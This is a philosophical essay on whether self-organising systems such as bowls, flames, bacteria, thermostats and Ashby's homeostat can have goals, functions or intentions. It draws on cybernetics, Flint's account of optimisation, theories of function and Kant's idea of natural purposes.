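# Can self-organising systems have intentions? Agency, purpose and what a formal model would need

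## What are self-organisation, agency and intention?

Self-organisation occurs when interactions among a system's parts produce order without an outside plan or controller. Flocks of birds, whirlpools and growing crystals are standard examples. W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), coined the term "self-organizing system" in 1947. In *Self-Organizing Systems*, Carlos Gershenson (2024) offers a working notion rather than a strict definition, in which a system's elements interact to produce a global function or behaviour. For Gershenson, calling a system self-organising is partly a choice of description.

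Many such systems repeatedly reach the same state and return to it after a disturbance. From outside this looks like purpose, and scientists often describe it with words such as "goal", "choice" and "decision". Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether those words are ever literally true of the system, partly because people use the same word for several different things.

### States, attractors and noise

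A system's state is the set of values that fixes its condition at a given moment. For a ball rolling in a bowl, these are its position and velocity. The system's dynamics are the rule by which its state changes. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that the system moves towards from a range of starting points. That range is called the basin of attraction. The Santa Fe Institute's *basin of attraction* entry compares it to a drainage basin, where all the surface water runs to the lowest point.

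Dissipation is the loss of usable energy to the surroundings, mostly as heat. Without friction to dissipate its energy, the ball would roll back and forth for ever, and the bottom of the bowl would not be an attractor. Noise is random disturbance.

In many physical models, noise and friction have the same origin, as Hong (2022) explains in *An Introduction to Langer's Theory*. Suppose a physicist wants to follow one large molecule in water without tracking the water. The equations then include the water's effect as two terms, a random force and friction. The water molecules move deterministically, but they count as noise because the physicist left them out of the system.

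### Five cases

A ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. The state that persists is a position. Friction stops the ball, gravity and the shape of the bowl hold it there, and none of these depends on the ball. The ball needs no energy to stay at rest.

When a thin layer of oil lies on a hot plate and the temperature difference between bottom and top passes a threshold, the oil begins to circulate. Warm oil rises, cools at the surface and sinks nearby. This pattern, called a convection cell, persists while the oil moves through it. Heat from the plate drives the circulation, which carries that heat upwards. The cell disappears if someone turns the plate off, and a cell forms again if they turn it back on.

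A candle flame recovers less easily. Its heat melts wax, the wick draws the liquid up, the heat vaporises it, and the burning vapour supplies heat to melt more wax. The hot reaction zone persists, and the reaction helps maintain the conditions it needs. If a puff of air blows the candle out, it stays out, although the wax, wick and oxygen are still there. In dynamical terms, "lit" and "unlit" are two attractors while the wax lasts, and the puff moves the candle from one basin to the other.

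A thermostat is not self-organising, because engineers designed it. It compares the temperature of a room with a set point, switching the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. This feedback maintains the room's temperature at a value that a person chose, but the thermostat does nothing to maintain its own wiring.

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* is the most complicated of the five. It swims in straight runs of about one second, separated by tumbles of about a tenth of a second that point it in a new direction, according to *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*. *Autotaxis of a Run-and-Tumble Agent via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the cell compares the concentration of sugar in the recent past with that in the more distant past, and tumbles less often when the concentration is rising. Runs up the gradient therefore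 last longer than runs down it, so the cell drifts towards the sugar without steering.

The bacterium makes this comparison chemically. When an attractant such as sugar reaches the receptors, it lowers the activity of an enzyme, CheA, which reduces the amount of a protein signal that triggers tumbling. Other enzymes then add methyl groups to the receptors, or remove them, over roughly 1 to 30 seconds. *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* reports that, after a sudden step in concentration, this brings the receptors' activity back almost exactly to its earlier level. Because the methyl groups change slowly, they act as a short-term memory of how much attractant there was a few seconds ago.

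So the sensing system maintains its own resting activity, not a particular level of sugar. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024) identifies the relevant signal as the rate of change of the logarithm of the concentration. The cell's metabolism, which sugar can fuel, maintains the membrane and the enzymes, including those used for sensing. The same paper calls moving up the gradient the "goal" of the chemotaxis system. Biologists often write this way, usually without saying how much they mean by it.

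### A noisy system with two wells

Imagine a particle in a liquid, moving along a line over a landscape with two hollows, or wells. Let V(x) be the height of the landscape at position x. Friction is heavy, so the particle slides downhill at a speed proportional to the slope, while molecules of the liquid knock it about at random:

dx/dt = −dV/dx + random kicks of strength D

The noise strength D has the same units as V, and in a liquid it rises with temperature. Hong gives the long-run probability density at x as proportional to exp(−V(x)/D), which physicists call the Boltzmann distribution.

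Now let the two wells have the same curvature κ at the bottom, let one be deeper than the other by 2D, and let the barrier between them be much higher than D. Near its lowest point each well is roughly a parabola. Adding up exp(−V/D) over a parabola gives exp(−V_min/D) × √(2πD/κ), where V_min is the height of the lowest point. The square root is the same for both wells and cancels, which leaves

time in deeper well / time in shallower well = exp(2) ≈ 7.39

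The particle therefore spends 7.39/8.39 of its time in the deeper well, or about 88%, and about 12% in the other.

The particle "prefers" the deeper well only in the sense that it takes longer to leave. It enters both wells equally often, because with only two wells the visits alternate. The rate of escape falls exponentially with the height of the barrier divided by the noise strength D, so if the wells are equally curved, a barrier that is higher by 2D takes about 7.39 times as long to cross on average. The particle then spends 88% of its time in the deeper well. Doubling the noise cuts that share to 73%, and halving it raises the share to 98%. Curvature also matters, because a narrow well has less room in it. At the original noise level, if the deeper well were a hundred times more sharply curved than the shallower one, its share would drop to about 42%.

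These facts make "prefers" sound odd, but they don't rule it out, since economists use the same formula for people. As Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Axiomatic Tests for the Boltzmann Distribution*, the Boltzmann distribution in physics is the multinomial logit in economics. There it gives the probability that someone picks each option when they are trying to pick the best one but make errors in evaluating them. A shopper whose two options differ in value by twice the noise would take the better one 88% of the time. The paper's main theorem gives six conditions on observed frequencies, across different temperatures and sets of available states, that all hold exactly when some energy function generates the frequencies through the Boltzmann formula. An economist can read the same function, with its sign reversed, as a utility, so we can't use frequencies of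 this kind to determine whether they come from a particle or from someone making choices.

If "chooses" means more than producing certain frequencies, the difference must lie in the process that produces them. In the economist's story, someone evaluates both options and may misjudge one. The particle responds only to the slope and the kicks at its current position. While it is in one well, the depth of the other has no effect on it. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) describes a richer process, in which a decision-maker with limited resources changes its initial choice probabilities, weighing gains in utility against the information processing the change requires. But the model assumes a decision-maker, and its thermodynamic formulas cannot show that a given physical system is one.

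### Goals, actions, decisions and intentions

Goal-directedness has the weakest requirements. A system is goal-directed if it reaches or maintains a certain outcome from many starting points and despite disturbances. The philosopher Ernest Nagel divided this into persistence, returning to course after a disturbance, and plasticity, reaching the outcome from different starting points. In *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, the science writer Philip Ball (2023) notes that researchers can measure both in some cases, such as bacterial chemotaxis. A marble in a bowl also shows both, which is one reason to doubt that stability is enough for having a goal.

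Agency is the capacity to act, rather than merely be changed. In the loosest sense described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, anything that causes a change acts, so agents are nearly everywhere. On the standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, an agent is a being that can act intentionally, typically for reasons. Davidson thought that acting intentionally required language, which would exclude every animal except humans. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed an intermediate notion, "minimal agency", which requires a unified system, distinct from its surroundings, that regulates its exchanges with them according to a goal or norm. They count bacteria as agents.

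López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, find no consensus on when a self-organising or goal-directed system becomes an agent. They set the threshold at anticipation, meaning that an agent adjusts how it interacts with its environment based on possible futures.

A decision requires alternatives and something that determines which one is taken. The philosopher Alfred Mele argues that to decide is to form an intention, usually because of a prior intention to settle some practical question. Biologists use the word more freely. In the biologist C. H. Waddington's picture of embryonic development, a cell is a ball rolling down a landscape of branching valleys, and biologists call what happens at a fork a "cell-fate decision". The fork offers alternatives, at least to an observer who can see the landscape, but a slope or a chance push may be all that determines which valley the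 ball enters. The bacterium is a harder case, because its own chemistry shifts the odds that it will carry on or tumble at any moment of a run. But it does not pick its new direction, which is largely left to chance when it tumbles.

An intention is a state that represents an outcome and guides action towards it. Most philosophers of action take this state to be mental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives one version of this view, in which an intention is a representation "such as to guide and control what it represents". An intention can exist before any behaviour shows it, as when someone intends to review a book they have not yet opened.

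Some followers of Anscombe, Michael Thompson among them, deny that intention is a mental state. For Thompson, to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it. He means progress towards the *intentional* completion of an act, so a flame does not have intentions just because it is always in the middle of some process. Mistakes are also a problem for the view. A person who intends to walk home by the shortest route may have taken a wrong turn, and it is then hard to say what, other than an intention, still directs the walk at an outcome that is now impossible. The particle in the shallower well has made no comparable mistake.

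Intentionality is the property of being about something, or of representing it, and is distinct from intention despite its name. Beliefs, hopes and fears have it, as do intentions. A belief that it is raining is about the rain, but someone can hold that belief without intending anything. A mental state can also be about something that does not exist, as when someone admires Sherlock Holmes. The bacterium could have intentionality without having intentions. Its methyl groups reflect the sugar concentration of a few seconds ago. If that is enough to make them *about* the past concentration, which is open to dispute, then the cell has a little intentionality. Attributing an intention to the cell would take a further argument, since a record of where it has been is not a representation of an outcome to bring about.

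### Three questions about agent language

We can judge a description of a system as an agent by how well it predicts what the system does. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is a method for making such predictions. We treat the system as rational, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and expect it to act on them. Philip Ball illustrates the benefit with a cannonball and a pigeon dropped from a tower. Newton's laws are enough to predict the cannonball's path, but to predict the pigeon's, it helps to assume that the pigeon does not want to hit the ground.

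Success of this kind comes in degrees. An observer who treats *E. coli* as a sugar-seeker will predict the direction of its drift correctly, but will get the speed wrong by also assuming that it makes full use of its information. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) reports a comparison by Henry Mattingly and colleagues in which an ideal cell that used all the information in the molecules reaching it drifted a few times faster than simulated cells.

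Whether anything in the system matches the description is a separate question. Realists about mental states hold that a system can properly be said to have beliefs and desires only if it has internal states with the right contents, however good the predictions are. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that a drive, which need not represent anything, can sometimes explain an animal's behaviour as well as a desire can. In such a case, attributing a desire to the animal might predict its behaviour well even though it has no internal state that is a desire.

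Someone who accepts that a thermostat's set point is a goal may still hold that the goal belongs to the householder who turned the dial. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue more generally that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell may all show stable or recurrent behaviour, but the norms that govern their persistence have different origins. The thermostat's norm comes from the householder, but no one set a target for the flame, and it is unclear whether the flame's persistence is therefore its own goal or whether it has no goal at all.

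## Does settling into stable states give a system a goal?

The simplest proposal is that a system's goal is whatever state it reliably returns to. The bottom of the bowl would then be the ball's goal, and the particle with two wells would have two goals, spending more time at one than the other. Cyberneticists of the 1940s and 1950s defended something close to this, partly because it let them talk about purpose without supposing that future events cause earlier ones.

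### Purpose as the correction of error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gives the best-known early account of purposeful behaviour. It calls behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it, as Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*.

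A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in this sense, because signals from the target steer it. When its course differs from the target's direction, the difference corrects the course. Engineers call this negative feedback, and Rosenblueth and colleagues use "teleological" to mean behaviour controlled by it. A clock is not purposeful, because its orderly movement has no final condition. Neither is a gun, since it works just as well when someone fires it at random.

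A ball in a bowl also moves in a way that narrows the gap between its position and the bottom. It does not qualify as purposeful in the 1943 classification, but only because purposeful behaviour there has to be active, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy. Feedback alone would not exclude the ball. If the bowl is full of treacle, the ball's position x near the bottom obeys

dx/dt = −k(x − x\*)

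where x\* is the lowest point and k sets the speed of return. The same equation describes the temperature of a room whose heating and cooling work harder the further the temperature is from a set point x\*. From a record of x alone, nobody could tell which system produced it.

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) was content to call the behaviour of any stable system "goal-seeking", as long as the word carried no metaphysical implications. When a pendulum is pushed to either side, for example, a force develops in the opposite direction, and a medieval scientist would have said that the pendulum seeks the centre.

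### A machine that changes its own settings

A pendulum always returns to the centre by the same means. Ashby wanted to explain learning, in which the means change. A kitten may walk straight into the first fire it meets, but an experienced cat moves closer as the fire burns low and further away as it flares up. Ashby built the homeostat to show how a machine could improve in this way without anyone specifying the improvement.

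The homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The further a magnet swung from the centre, the more current its unit sent to the other three, and these currents pushed their magnets. The settings of the connections fixed the direction of each current and how much of it got through. With some settings, all four magnets returned to the centre after a nudge, but with others, each movement caused a larger one and the magnets swung further and further from the centre.

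Each unit also had a stepping switch with 25 positions, whose values Ashby took from a table of random numbers. Four switches gave 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and that unit's switch stepped through its positions until the magnet came back. The machine therefore kept changing its settings until it reached a stable combination.

In one demonstration, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and then reversed the connection by hand, which made the unit unstable. The magnet swung away from its central position, and the switch stepped once to a new value, which happened to restore stability. After a second reversal, three new values failed before the fourth worked.

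Ashby compared the homeostat with an ordinary automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects the automatic pilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it will keep increasing any small roll. A homeostat connected the same way would also increase the roll at first. But once the roll grew large enough, the homeostat would keep changing its settings until it reached one that levelled the aircraft.

The homeostat is a better candidate for having a goal than the ball, because it reaches the same outcome by different means. Still, it contains no representation of that outcome and does not compare settings before using them. The 45-degree limit matters to its operation only because Ashby wired the relays to close there.

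An animal's physiological limits seem less arbitrary. Ashby defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps an animal's "essential variables" within such limits. For blood glucose, these are roughly 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. A kitten's first behaviour towards a fire can then be wrong, because it takes the kitten's skin temperature out of range. But Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) treats survival as partly a matter of how we choose to describe the animal. After an encounter with a cat, a mouse might have one ear or two, or be in four pieces. For practical reasons, we decide which of these states to call a "living mouse", and the mouse survives if it remains in one of them. This defines survival precisely, but it doesn't explain why those states should be a goal for the mouse rather than a category we use.

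### Does every settled system contain adapted forms?

Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962) extended the argument from machines to everything that obeys fixed laws. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* reproduces the core passage. Systems generally go to equilibrium, and most of a system's states are not equilibria, so a system approaching equilibrium goes from a larger number of states to a smaller one. It leaves some states and stays in others, which Ashby called selection "in the purely objective sense". He concluded that any isolated, deterministic system with unchanging laws will develop organisms adapted to their environments.

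The premise that systems settle into stable states is too strong. In the notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* (2025), the statistician Cosma Shalizi points out that chaotic Hamiltonian systems can wander over essentially all their possible states without going to an equilibrium. Hamiltonian systems follow the laws of frictionless mechanics, which keep energy constant. These laws also preserve volume in the space of states, so a spread of starting points never shrinks into a smaller region. Similarly, a clock hand that steps through twelve positions keeps returning to every position, because each has exactly one predecessor.

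A system can settle only if many of its states lead to a few. In mechanics this usually requires friction, which transfers energy to surroundings not included in the description. Ashby's word "isolated" therefore makes the argument harder to defend. In classical mechanics, a sealed box of molecules has no attractors if we describe it molecule by molecule, although it may appear to settle if we record only its temperature and pressure.

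When a system does settle, calling the result an adapted organism may not mean much. The forms that remain are those that resist change under the system's laws, and a pebble can do that. Shalizi quotes the claim that every deterministic system evolves its own sort of life and intelligence, "possibly in the zero degree". That qualification makes the claim much easier to accept, but the claim then no longer helps to distinguish a pebble from a mouse.

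### Optimising systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimising system more carefully, as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so despite perturbations. The system includes both whatever does the work and whatever it works on. For example, a building crew, their food, their materials and the site make up one system, which tends towards a finished house. If someone removes a few walls at night, the crew will put them back the next day.

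Flint applies the definition to a ball and a tree, and it extends easily to a thermostat:

| System | Basin of attraction | Target set | Recovers from | What would change the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | The ball anywhere in the valley | The ball at the bottom | Shoves that leave it in the valley | Reshaping the valley |
| Room with a thermostat | A range of room temperatures, with the equipment working | Air close to the set point | An open window | A small turn of the dial |
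| Tree in fertile soil | Anything from a seed to a mature tree | A full-sized tree, with any arrangement of branches | Loss of leaves or branches, or even a cut at the base of the trunk | Changing the genes in all its cells |

Something can last without being an optimising system. If someone nudges a satellite, it stays in its new orbit rather than returning to the old one. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it does not bring back molecules that escape.

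The definition can also be used to compare systems. The thermostat and heater are separate from the air they regulate, but no part of a tree grows the rest of it. Adding a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom of the valley makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier. It also makes the system fragile in a new way, since changing a few bits in the robot's memory could disable it or make it send the ball to the top instead. Flint sets aside whether a tree intends to grow, and suggests that people who expect a central mind in such cases are projecting a picture of themselves onto the system.

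### Three objections

The most familiar objection is that the definition includes too much. A candle flame that shrinks in a draught grows back, so it qualifies along with the ball. Flint accepts the ball as a weak case on a continuous scale of robustness, and *Defining optimization* discusses attractors as "boring optimization". Including such cases is reasonable if we only want to classify behaviour. But if we want the goal to explain the behaviour, calling the bottom of the valley the ball's goal adds nothing to an explanation based on gravity, friction and the shape of the ground.

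It is also unclear how much smaller than the basin the target set must be. Animals end up dead from every starting point, even with veterinary care, but we do not want to call death their goal. Flint's definition can exclude it, because the atoms of an animal have vastly more arrangements in which it is dead than in which it is alive. But if we instead count the positions and postures that a zoologist would record, a dead mouse has far fewer than a living one, so death is no longer excluded for this reason.

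A second objection is that we can choose the goal after seeing the result. *Defining optimization* notes that, whatever happens, someone could claim that the system was optimising for exactly that outcome. We can rule out some of these claims by perturbing the system. If we move one billiard ball while several are rolling, they will probably come to rest in a different arrangement, so the original arrangement was not a target in Flint's sense.

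Perturbing a system is less help in identifying its goal when the system really has an attractor, because it may hold several quantities steady at once. For example, a thermostat that holds a room at 20°C also keeps the length of a metal rod on the shelf constant. Observing where the system settles doesn't show which of these is the goal. An experimenter could find out which one the device responds to by heating the rod and the sensor separately.

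An observer, rather than the system itself, may decide what counts as success. Gershenson and Heylighen, in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, repeat an example from the cyberneticist Stafford Beer. Ice cream approaches the temperature of its surroundings both in the freezer and on the table. We say it becomes disorganised on the table because we wanted it frozen.

The third objection, and I think the most serious for the proposal, concerns failure.

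 A system inside the basin reaches the target, and a system outside it goes somewhere else. Neither has made a mistake.

Flint's example of a program that finds the square root of two shows the difficulty. The program starts with a guess, x, and repeatedly moves it down the slope of (x² − 2)², a curve with two lowest points, at about 1.414 and −1.414. Flint says that the program will still converge on the right answer if someone overwrites the guess while it is running. But if they overwrite it with −1, the program settles on −1.414, and if they overwrite it with 100, each step overshoots by more than the last until the program crashes. A user who wanted the positive root would call both results failures. In the dynamics, though, −1.414 is as much an attractor as 1.414, and 100 is just a point outside both basins.

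Feedback does not solve the problem of defining a machine's goal by where it settles. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine built to hit a moving light, which overshoots, corrects too strongly, and swings ever more widely until it misses. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water towards the mouth. The patient's movement counts as a failure because the patient was trying to drink. But if a machine's goal is the state it reliably reaches, hitting the light was never this machine's goal, and missing it does not count as a failure.

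In *Thoughts on Teleology*, Israel Scheffler (1959) raised a related problem about absent goals. A cat may wait beside a mousehole when there is no mouse inside. No signal from a mouse can be guiding the cat, and it will never reach the final condition of catching one there, yet it seems natural to say that it is waiting for a mouse.

### Persistence and natural selection

In biology, a heart that cannot pump has failed because it is still supposed to pump. Many philosophers trace this "supposed to" to natural selection. Selection by stability also makes some forms more common as others disappear, but it does so without copying.

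Suppose a beach starts with 1,000 hard pebbles and 1,000 soft ones. Half of the remaining hard pebbles wear away every hundred years, and half of the remaining soft ones every ten. After a century, about 500 hard pebbles and one soft pebble are left. The hard pebbles have gone from 50% of the total to 99.8%, although their number has halved and no pebble has become harder.

Natural selection requires individuals that reproduce, vary, and pass on differences that affect survival or reproduction. A bacterium with a useful mutation can have about a billion descendants after 30 rounds of division. Any of them may mutate again, and if the new mutation is fatal, the others still carry the useful one. A pebble that became harder would not make copies of itself. Copying therefore lets improvements accumulate, which helps explain how bacteria evolved something as intricate as chemotaxis.

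Ashby recognised that copying can make a lifeless planet unstable. If one occurrence of a chemical pattern makes others more likely, a single departure from the lifeless state can be enough to start life. Over the ages, certain patterns of genes survive rather than individual organisms, especially patterns that build some protection between themselves and the world, such as a tortoise's shell or a human brain.

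The homeostat falls between the pebbles and the bacteria. In an introduction to a reprint of Ashby's 1962 paper, Jeffrey Goldstein compares the homeostat's random resetting to mutation. The machine does try variants and keep those that work, but it takes each new switch position from a table of random numbers instead of modifying a copy of one that worked before.

### Functions that depend on history

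The etiological account of function explains what a trait is for by how it came to be there. Larry Wright (1973), in *Functions*, proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping, so pumping is the function and the noise is a side effect. This gives a reason to pick one effect out of many, and the attractor proposal offers no such reason.

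Wright's conditions do not require copying, and some things that merely persist seem to meet them. A candle flame's heat melts wax, and the heat is still there because it melts wax. The philosopher Mark Bedau discusses a stick that a stream has pinned against a rock. The stick creates a backwash that holds it in place. It is there because it creates the backwash, but hardly anyone would say that the stick's purpose is to create backwash.

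Ruth Millikan's version excludes both cases by requiring ancestors. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) says, roughly, that an item has a function if it is a copy of earlier items that performed that function and it exists partly because they did. The item itself need not perform the function. A deformed heart that has never pumped still has the function of pumping because it descends from hearts that did. Likewise, the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, even though most never do.

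Justin Garson (2017), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that something can have a function without being copied. When the brain strengthens some synapses and eliminates others, a surviving synapse may owe its survival to what it did, even though it has left no copies. On Garson's account, this history gives the synapse a function, provided that it belongs to a population whose members affect one another's chances of survival. That condition is meant to exclude pebbles on a beach, which mostly wear away independently. The stick and the flame do not qualify either, because neither outlasted any competitors.

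Garson seems right that retention can partly fill the role usually assigned to reproduction. There must have been alternatives, one of which remained because of its effects. Persistence alone is not enough, because a thing can last for a long time without having been selected from anything.

Millikan's account bases function on history, so if a bacterium came together by chance, molecule for molecule like an ordinary one, none of its parts would have a function, even though it would swim towards sugar just as well. Some philosophers find this unacceptable and look instead for norms in how an organism maintains itself now.

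Having a function is also not the same as having an intention. Agents are subject to at least three kinds of constraint, which come from being a persisting thing, from natural selection and from reason. Agents that arise from lifeless matter become subject to these in that order. Selection needs fairly stable individuals to act on, so it cannot explain where the first ones came from. Reasoning, in the sense of considering several actions, predicting their results and choosing between them, needs machinery that has to evolve by selection first. Engineers, however, can build a reasoning system that did not evolve.

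A ball in a bowl only persists, but a plant is also a product of selection. It bends towards a window because ancestors that bent towards the light caught more of it. This gives the plant's bending a reason, even if nothing in the plant represents that reason. Dennett calls reasons of this kind "free-floating rationales". A gardener who moves the pot closer to the window can have the same reason, but has also considered leaving the pot where it was.

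## What did Kant mean by a natural purpose?

Philosophers who look for an organism's purposes in its present organisation rather than its ancestry often start from Immanuel Kant. In the second part of his *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), which J. H. Bernard translated as *Kant's Critique of Judgement*, Kant asks why we think of plants and animals in terms of purposes and what this entitles us to believe about them.

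Kant defines a purpose (or "end", in some translations) as the object of a concept, where we regard the concept as the cause of the object. The standard example is an artefact, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* explains. In a case from Beisbart's *Kant's Characterization of Natural Ends* (2009), a carver's arms produce a flute, but an idea of the flute determines how the arms move.

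On this definition, an effect can help to explain its own cause without anything travelling backwards in time. A house brings in rent only after it is built, but the owner thought of the rent beforehand, and that thought was a reason to build the house. Kant holds that there are only two kinds of causality. In real causation, causes precede their effects, and in "ideal" causation, the representation of an effect helps to bring it about.

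Usefulness alone does not make something a purpose. When the sea withdrew from parts of northern Europe, it left sand where pines grow well. Kant sees no reason to say the sand is there for the pines, because the sea's movements already explain why it is there. The same reasoning counts against saying that a ball rolling in a bowl has the goal of reaching the bottom.

Anyone who found a regular hexagon drawn in the sand of an apparently uninhabited country would conclude that a rational being had drawn it, because it is far too unlikely that wind, waves or animals made it. The hexagon is therefore a purpose, but a product of art rather than of nature. Kant asks whether anything could be both a purpose and a product of nature.

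### The tree and the watch

In section 64, Kant provisionally describes a natural purpose as "both cause and effect of itself". A tree fits this description. It produces other trees of the same species, so the species maintains itself. It also produces itself as an individual when it grows, by taking in raw material and turning it into its own kind of substance.

The tree's parts also maintain one another. The tree produces its leaves, and the leaves keep the tree alive, since stripping them off repeatedly will kill it. Kant adds that a bud grafted onto another tree grows into a plant of the bud's own kind. We could therefore think of every twig as a separate tree, living as a parasite on the rest.

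In section 65 he replaces the provisional answer with two conditions:

- *Dependence on the whole.* The parts, in their existence and their form, are possible only through their relation to the whole.
- *Mutual production.* The parts combine into a whole by being cause and effect of one another's form.

A watch meets the condition of dependence on the whole, because each wheel is there for what it does in the watch. It fails the condition of mutual production, because one wheel moves another but does not make it. The watch also cannot replace a missing part, correct a fault in its original construction, repair itself or produce more watches. A watchmaker who had an idea of the whole made the parts. Kant says that a machine has only "moving power", whereas an organism has "formative power", which it passes on to the materials it takes in.

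The phrase "possible only through their relation to the whole" is puzzling because, as Beisbart points out, a single line in the sand can exist without the rest of the hexagon. Kreines (2005), in *The Inexplicability of Kant's Naturzweck*, takes the condition to be about why the parts are present. A watch spring behaves as any piece of metal with that shape and composition would, but the watch contains this spring, rather than one that snaps when wound, because of what it does in the watch.

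### Why a convection cell would fail

Kant called a natural purpose a "self-organising being" about 150 years before Ashby used the term, but he meant much more than order without an outside controller. A convection cell has that kind of order, so it does not fail Kant's test in the way the watch does.

The parts of the cell affect one another. Rising oil pushes cooler oil aside, and sinking oil makes room for more to rise. But no portion of the oil produces another or replaces one that has been lost. The oil was in the pan before the pattern formed, and it will still be there after the heat is off. The oil also doesn't depend on the whole in Kant's sense, because we can explain the pattern from the heat, the weight of the oil and its resistance to flow, without having to think of any part as being there for the sake of the circulation.

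Kant similarly treats crystals as products of matter's mechanical laws in the *Methodology of the Teleological Power of Judgment*, a later part of the book, where he also lists water, air and soil among things with no internal purposiveness. A candle flame comes closer to being a natural purpose because it keeps itself supplied with fuel, but ordinary chemistry can explain this too. The bacterium comes much closer than either, because its enzymes help to build the membrane that keeps them together.

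Kant did not think that a flame or a crystal could be the first step towards an organism. He was willing to consider that one species might descend from another, with some water animals gradually becoming amphibians and then land animals. But he agreed with the naturalist Johann Friedrich Blumenbach that it was contrary to reason to suppose that lifeless matter had formed itself, by mechanical laws, into something that preserves itself. He would have rejected Ashby's claim that any isolated system with unchanging laws will develop organisms.

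### Mechanism and purpose

If organisms are natural products, we should try to explain them as we explain other such products. Kant thinks this leads to an antinomy, an apparent contradiction between principles we have good reason to accept. The first maxim is that we must judge the production of all material things to be possible by mechanical laws alone. The second is that we cannot judge some of them this way and must think of them in terms of purposes.

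We can read each maxim as constitutive, stating how things are, or as regulative, only guiding our inquiry. If the maxims are constitutive, they amount to "all material things are possible by mechanical laws alone" and "some are not", and one of these must be false. If they are regulative, we should look for mechanical explanations as far as we can and also think about organisms in terms of purposes. Kant argues that these do not conflict, because we can keep looking for mechanisms without claiming that everything has a purely mechanical origin.

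According to Kant, people who dissect plants and animals always assume that nothing in an organism is there in vain. Kant thought they could no more give this up than the principle that nothing happens by chance. For example, an anatomist who finds small flaps inside a vein may ask what they are for. The answer, that they stop blood from flowing backwards, suggests measuring pressure and the stiffness of the tissue next.

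Kant's distinction between regulative and constitutive principles is connected to his distinction between two uses of judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes judgement as thinking of a particular thing under something universal. In determining judgement we already have the universal, as when a botanist checks whether a specimen fits the definition of a grass. In reflecting judgement we have only the particular and must find a universal for it. Kant assigns the concept of a natural purpose to reflecting judgement. When we study an organism, we use a distant analogy with our own purposeful action to look for the laws that govern the organism.

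This leaves partly open how to combine mechanical and purposive explanation in a single case. Kant subordinates mechanism to purpose. He allows that skin, bone and hair may form by mechanical laws, but says we must still think in terms of purposes about whatever gathers the right material, shapes it and puts it in the right place.

Commentators also disagree about what Kant means by "mechanical". Many take it to mean causality in general, but on that reading he seems to contradict the *Critique of Pure Reason*, where causality is a constitutive principle. Peter McLaughlin avoids this problem by taking mechanism to be a narrower kind of causality, in which the parts of a thing determine the whole.

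### The blade of grass

Section 75 of the *Critique of Judgment* begins by distinguishing two claims, and the rest of the argument depends on this distinction. The first is that only a cause acting on intentions could have produced a certain thing, which is a claim about the thing and would need proof. The second is that, given the character of our minds, we can understand how the thing is possible only by thinking of such a cause. This is a claim about how we have to think.

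Kant is confident that humans cannot understand how a mechanism alone could produce organisms, but he does not rule out that such a mechanism exists. He says it is absurd to hope for another Newton who could explain how even a blade of grass is produced by natural laws that no intention has ordered. He adds almost at once that it would be presumptuous to deny that nature has a hidden mechanism sufficient to produce organisms.

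Kant treats the argument from design in the same way. He thinks the study of purposes in nature shows only that we cannot make sense of organisms without thinking of them as products of an intelligent cause. This does not entitle us to say that there is a God. According to Kant, we never observe intentions in nature, but add them in thought as a guide.

The intention we add belongs to an imagined cause of the grass, not to the grass. A tree can meet both of Kant's conditions without wanting, deciding or representing anything. In section 68 he says that no one can properly ascribe design to lifeless matter, though biologists may speak of the wisdom or economy of nature if they do not take nature to be an intelligent being. So even if a self-organising system counted as a natural purpose, this would not show that it had intentions.

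### A peculiarity of human understanding

Kant still has to explain why we cannot think about organisms in any other way. His explanation, in section 77, is that human understanding is "discursive": it works with general concepts and has to wait for experience to supply the particulars. The concept of a leaf, for example, does not tell us how many veins a given leaf will have. When we explain a material whole, we treat it as the joint effect of its parts. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

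1. The parts of an organism seem to depend on the whole.
2. The whole cannot have produced the parts that produced it, because it did not exist before they did.
3. An idea of the whole could have existed first.
4. Something produced by a cause that acts on an idea of it is a purpose.
5. We therefore think of the organism as a purpose.

Kant contrasts our understanding with an "intuitive" one, which would start from the whole and grasp the parts through it. Space is a rough analogy, because we can mark out a region only within the space around it. An intuitive understanding would not see the fit between an organism's parts as a lucky accident, so it would not need a purpose to explain it. Kant claims only that the idea of such a mind contains no contradiction, which is enough to show that our need for purposes may come from the kind of mind we have.

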